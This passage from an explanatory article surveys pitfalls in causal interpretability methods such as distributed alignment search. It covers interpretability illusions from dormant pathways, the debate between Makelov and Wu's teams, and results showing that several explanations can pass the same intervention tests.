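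This check separated misleading from genuine successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. But the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar natural ones helped in some cases, but no version was reliable in every case. Self-repair can also distort the result, because later components may react to the restriction.

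Very strong interventions can also hide differences between possible explanations. In an experiment with a small network of tanh units, two subcircuits (parts of the network that might explain its behaviour) reproduced the network's outputs equally well. When the experimenters set shared units to values within their normal range, one subcircuit predicted the network's response slightly better than the other. With values far outside that range, most subcircuits passed, probably because the tanh units had saturated, meaning their outputs had levelled off near the maximum or minimum.

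They also changed units outside the subcircuits, which should not have mattered. Changes within the normal range had little effect, but more extreme values made every subcircuit's predictions fail. With extreme values, one test was too easy and the other was impossible to pass, so neither helped to choose between the candidates.

An off-distribution intervention can still support the claim that a direction can control the output, even if it works through a hidden pathway. The hidden pathway is a problem when a researcher makes a claim about how the network produces its ordinary answers.

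### How a swap can activate a dormant pathway

The swapped direction can create a hidden pathway, even though both swapped values come from natural activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this works, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Let an activation have coordinates (x, y), where x is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and y is always 0. Later layers read y but ignore x, so the network doesn't use this activation to respond to the concept.

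An experimenter now swaps values along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, from an activation b = (1, 0) with the concept into an activation a = (−1, 0) without it. The result is

a + (d · b − d · a) d = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The output changes because y has changed from 0 to 1. The difference in x determined the size of the swap, and because the direction also includes y, part of the swap changed y. Makelov and colleagues call y a dormant direction and the apparent discovery of a feature an interpretability illusion. A random direction would be a poor control because DAS searches for directions that change the output in the desired way.

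Two checks expose the problem in this example. Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), which does not change the output because y is still 0. Removing the part of d that later layers ignore leaves only the y direction, and swapping along that direction also does not change the output because y is 0 in both activations.

A transformer's MLP can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space can't affect its output.

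Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in how GPT-2 small handles the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that represents which name comes first, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and once in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each swap removed, where 100% means that the lead disappeared on average.

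| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, while the one in the MLP fails both. Swapping the entire MLP activation even helped the model slightly. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues had to approximate the ignored part, because every direction there can affect some later component. They used the directions that three attention heads important for the task do not read. After they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, DAS still found an effective direction there, with a stronger effect than before.

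### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the check that removes the ignored part of a direction can also reject a direction that the network really uses. They show this with a toy network from the original paper, which copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

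h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network uses the third unit, but part of the direction (0, 0, 1) does not affect the output. Removing that part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. If x is 1 and the other input is 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure holds only if the remainder is left shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, because the swap then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden activation and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues, who note that the original code does this rescaling, say instead that it would make the direction look even more illusory. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in this toy network. With rescaling, the misleading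 direction also keeps its full effect, because the network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden activation, and the remainder of any direction lies along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one.

Their more general point still holds. A genuine feature direction will usually have some part that later layers ignore, so a weaker effect after removing that part doesn't prove that the direction is misleading. The whole-activation swap in GPT-2 is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the experimenter divides the direction.

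Even that swap can be interpreted another way. In the two-dimensional example, let p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2. Then y = (p − q)/√2, so one could say that the network represents the concept in both p and q, and that their effects normally cancel. Swapping only p stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but find it implausible for real models, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The result with random weights supports their view, since training can't have produced a cancelling pair there.

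Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result shows much of an effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The measure in the table can exaggerate small effects. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that removes nearly half of the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

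In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to change a fact, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the answer from the other prompt, and would probably not work for other facts. A fair test would be to train the direction on many facts and evaluate it on new ones. This objection doesn't apply to the task with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

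### How often DAS finds hidden pathways

Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways show that DAS readily uses a hidden pathway when one is available. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, as long as these pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalising abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

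Liu and Chen found little sign of this problem when they applied standard methods to unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their ordinary ranges. They also prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the main directions in which activations vary, so any success had to come from other directions. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes looked suspicious. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes looked suspicious on the "is" or "are" task when they excluded only the single most variable direction. They describe these cases only as candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

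The low rates are reassuring only about the kind of pathway that the check can detect. With the same threshold, the check caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when planted pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The dispute is only partly settled. DAS can find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, but how often this happens in practice is still unknown. A high success rate alone isn't enough to support claims about the model's normal computation, so the researcher should also swap the whole component and check the activity in later layers.

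### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every intervention stays within the normal range, the results may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough that the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations.

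The researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, a circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways that fitted their activations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, 159 in total, in which swapping the neurons' values always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

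When the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

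Some of this variety is unsurprising, because a circuit only has to be sufficient for the output, and a network with redundant parts can contain several sufficient circuits. The mappings are more troubling because they also passed the swapping tests. It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, where nobody can list all the candidates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proving that if an alignment map can be any reversible function, every network can be mapped perfectly to every algorithm that gives the same outputs on the task's inputs, under fairly weak assumptions. An alignment map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The experimenter swaps values in these coordinates and uses the map's inverse to convert the result back into an activation.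 The proof assumes, for instance, that different inputs produce different activations in each layer and that each layer can lead to every possible output.

An unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. Because each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

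Flexible maps gave high scores even for models that couldn't do the task. With randomly initialised language models, swaps on the Mary and John task produced the predicted answer 100% of the time. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to get high scores. This suggests that the complexity of the map needed for a good score may be a better sign of learning than the score.

Most researchers already restrict φ to linear functions, which prevents the general result. This assumes that networks encode features linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are encoded nonlinearly. A more flexible map could find such features, but there is no principled way to decide how flexible it should be.

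Linearity doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by assigning groups of neurons to variables, without a flexible map. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component, but they don't show that these criteria would leave only one explanation. As a pragmatic alternative, they consider accepting several explanations if each one lets researchers predict and control the network.

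A researcher can check whether a score reflects the network or the map by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. Choosing between explanations that both pass requires an intervention for which the explanations predict different outputs, preferably one within the normal range. Without such an intervention, the experiment supports only what the explanations have in common.
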